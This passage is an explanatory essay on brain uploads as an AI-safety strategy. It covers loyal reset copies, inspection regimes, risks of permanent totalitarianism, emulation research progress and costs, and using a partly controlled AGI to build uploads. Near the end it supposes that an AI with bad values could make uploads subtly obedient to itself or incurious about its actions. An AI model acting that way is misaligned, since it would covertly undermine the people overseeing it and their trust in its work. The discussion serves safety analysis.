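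The technique would make the copies productive as well as loyal. If someone saved an upload at its most alert moment, every copy could start work in that state and never get tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In a competitive economy, such groups could outbid uploads who objected to deletion. They might also be more willing to fight, because a superorganism that lost 90% of its members in a war, a catastrophe for an ordinary country, could replace them from saved copies.

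Superorganisms could provide the enforcement that the uploads-first proposal needs. There might be as many loyal officials as other residents, enough to detect secret experiments on minds. Two countries that distrusted each other could send teams of inspectors, with copies from each side, to check that neither was developing dangerous technology. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their memories would be wiped afterwards, so neither side would have to fear spying. Linking many such agreements could create a singleton without conquest.

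Shulman acknowledges that the same officials could enforce a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In human tyrannies, soldiers sometimes refuse orders and successors sometimes relax the rules. A police force reset to the same saved loyalties every morning would not do either. If its founders had chosen badly, or were a little more ruthless than they seemed, later generations would have no obvious way out.

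The officials may also have moral claims. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Deleting a copy isn't quite the same, because the copy loses everything since its last backup. Someone who had worked for an hour might not mind losing that time, but someone who had spent 50 years making friends and discoveries probably would.

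Consent doesn't fully answer this objection. The upload agrees before being copied, and the system is designed to prevent copies from changing their minds. A founder who chose only people comfortable with deletion would also be choosing an unusual group to decide what humanity values.

Resets also conflict with the purpose of the civilisation. A philosopher who returned to the same opinions every morning would never learn that those opinions were mistaken. A sensible arrangement might let the researchers keep their memories and reset only the guards, who can forget each day's work because their job is to enforce one rule. The guards would then have to judge whether researchers whose views had changed over centuries had become wiser or merely drifted, without understanding any of their reasoning. Filling the civilisation with copies of a few trusted people has a drawback too. A commenter on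 Wei Dai's list thought that a varied group would do better than clones, who might all become obsessed with the same insoluble problem.

Even a good system of control would have to hold for a very long time. If the chance of a serious failure were 1% per century, the civilisation would have about a 67% chance of getting through 40 centuries without one. At 5% per century, the chance would be about 13%. The 1% and 5% rates are invented. No human government has lasted 4,000 years, and no one knows how much better uploads could do.

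### How far brain emulation has got

Any such plan first requires a human upload, and researchers are a long way from producing one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They divide the work into recording a living brain's activity, mapping its structure after death, and building a working model from both.

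The table combines their account of progress with neuron counts from the website of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the connections | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
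| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth | Very small samples, in patients |

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about 600,000 times as many as the fly. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

Mapping brains is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the cost is heading towards about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion. Correcting the computer's tracing has been the most expensive part. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites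 a 2023 estimate for a mouse of $200 million to $300 million for the images and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to make the corrections. AI should be able to take over most of that work.

Recording is harder to improve. Methods fast enough to detect each signal usually capture few neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope researchers can use worms, flies and fish to learn how a neuron's structure determines what it does, then work out from a map alone how a larger brain behaves.

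Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its connections. Researchers have had a map of the worm's connections for almost 40 years, yet Carboncopies, a non-profit organisation that promotes brain emulation, wrote in December 2025 that there was still no validated working model of any brain. Models of the whole fly brain do predict some of the circuits involved in feeding and grooming. The most advanced worm model can move through a simulated environment, but it can't learn and doesn't represent any particular worm.

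Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces how the brain does it. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write convincingly in the person's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A civilisation of uploads would need emulations, because its members would spend nearly all their time in situations the original people never faced.

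### What a long-lived upload would need

Reproducing how experience changes neurons over hours, days and years may be both the hardest part of emulation and the part this proposal relies on most. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, distinguishes these slow changes from neurons' moment-to-moment responses, which scientists understand fairly well. Most existing models leave out the slow changes. Without them, an upload might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

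The slow changes are hard to study because the methods that show individual connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same connection again a week later. The changes also seem sensitive to small chemical differences. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a small genetic difference in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. The memo therefore predicts that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble someone on long-term medication, with a recognisable character but altered moods and habits of thought. A worse error might leave the upload effectively drunk or insane.

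This weakens an argument from the earlier debates that an upload which works at all will have roughly the original person's motives. That may be true on its first day, but over 4,000 years, small errors in how it learns could change it more than culture would, even if nobody edited it.

The memo also undermines the assumption about speed. It estimates that the first uploads would each need 10,000 to 40,000 of today's AI chips, mostly to hold the state of all the connections in memory. The simulation has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times normal speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. The calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds, so these chips could not run an upload at ten times normal speed, which allows only 10. At 1,000 times, a step would last a tenth of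 a microsecond, and a signal between chips could travel at most 30 metres in that time.

An upload running at five times normal speed would experience 20 years during a four-year lead. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips per upload, and its forecast is that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million chips by the end of 2027. One per cent of those chips could run 50 uploads, who would do 1,000 person-years of work in four years, the same amount as 250 ordinary people. Each hour of an upload's thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a well-paid professional's.

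These are rough estimates for early uploads on present-day hardware, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices behind them. Purpose-built chips could be much faster. In 1994 Hanson described a seven-millimetre upload that would think roughly 260 times faster than a person, running on molecular machinery that still doesn't exist. A team with a four-year lead couldn't wait for such hardware, though a singleton could.

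One participant in the 2010 debate thought that slow early uploads would be an advantage. If it took years for the technology to become commercially useful, governments would have time to understand and regulate it. But the uploads couldn't get far ahead of anyone during those years. If uploading arrived late, when fast computers were plentiful, a short lead would be worth far more, but governments would have less time to prepare.

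### Brain research and brain-like AI

Trying to develop uploads sooner could also bring forward the danger they are meant to prevent. Salamon says that uploading needs powerful computers, brain imaging, and enough neuroscience to turn the images into a working model. All three would also help someone build an AI that borrows the brain's methods. The AI's designer might need only a few general principles, such as how the cortex learns, and these could be known long before anyone can make the nearly complete copy of a person's brain that an upload requires. The resulting AI might be as hard to understand as a brain but lack a human's values.

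Turchin thinks this objection is somewhat weaker now, because today's leading AI systems are already neural networks loosely inspired by brains and are already hard to understand. The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make AI arrive only about a day sooner, since neuroscience now contributes little to AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

That is reassuring about small grants, but not necessarily about a serious attempt to make uploads come first. If the effect grew in proportion to the money, $100 billion would bring AI forward by 1,000 days, or nearly three years. The effect probably wouldn't stay proportional, since the easiest discoveries tend to come early, but the objection would matter again for any programme large enough to make uploads arrive first.

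That change of order is unlikely because AI is already ahead. AI systems do much of the work of AI research, while researchers have not yet convincingly emulated a worm. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and human uploads only afterwards. Turchin came to a similar view of uploading and turned to alternatives, such as an AI that models how the parts of a human mind work together without copying any particular brain.

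The proposal therefore depends on an agreement to stop improving AI, which would itself provide much of what uploads were supposed to provide. A century-long halt would give ordinary people a century to think, while one that collapsed within months would leave no time to make uploads. Uploads would make the most difference if the halt lasted long enough to build them but not long enough for biological researchers to finish the work. The memo gives only about a 1% chance that uploads would be useful for safety and that countries would also manage to agree on a halt.

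### Uploads built by AI

Salamon raised the possibility of using a partly controlled AGI to make uploads, who would then design a more advanced AI with greater care. Uploading would then not have to come before AGI, as long as the first AGI was neither powerful enough to take over nor free to improve itself in the meantime.

The memo's author estimates that even a very capable AI would need about six months for the whole process if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before researchers can test how they learn. The author would also want to emulate at least one complete mouse before scanning a human, because the scan destroys the brain and a missing measurement can't be recovered. Scanning a human brain in a year might take 16,000 microscopes.

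Any halt to AI development would have to last that long. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 54% chance of lasting 12 months, and after those 12 months the uploads would still have all their work to do.

People would also have to trust the AI that built the uploads. An AI with bad values could make uploads that were slightly more obedient to it, or slightly less curious about what it was doing. If people trusted the AI completely, they might ask it for help with the questions they wanted the uploads to answer. So the plan makes most sense for an AI they could trust only with work they could check. Much of the work of building uploads can be checked. Researchers can compare an AI's tracing of a neuron with the original images, and test an emulated mouse against recordings from the living mouse.

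It is less clear that uploads would then be the best use of such an AI. The memo's author doubts that an uploaded person would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI, since developers can inspect and retrain an AI much more freely, and no human has ever been in an upload's position. Language models have also learned much about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. But a model that can describe what people value may not share those values, and interviews can't reveal what someone would conclude after 500 years of thought. The memo sets aside whether uploads might help with a long reflection after the transition to advanced AI.

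That later use requires the most fidelity, and researchers would find fidelity over long periods the hardest to check. They could compare an upload with what friends remember of the original person, or with tests that person took while alive. But to find out how faithful the upload remained after 50 years of experience, they would have to run it for ten years, even at five times normal speed.
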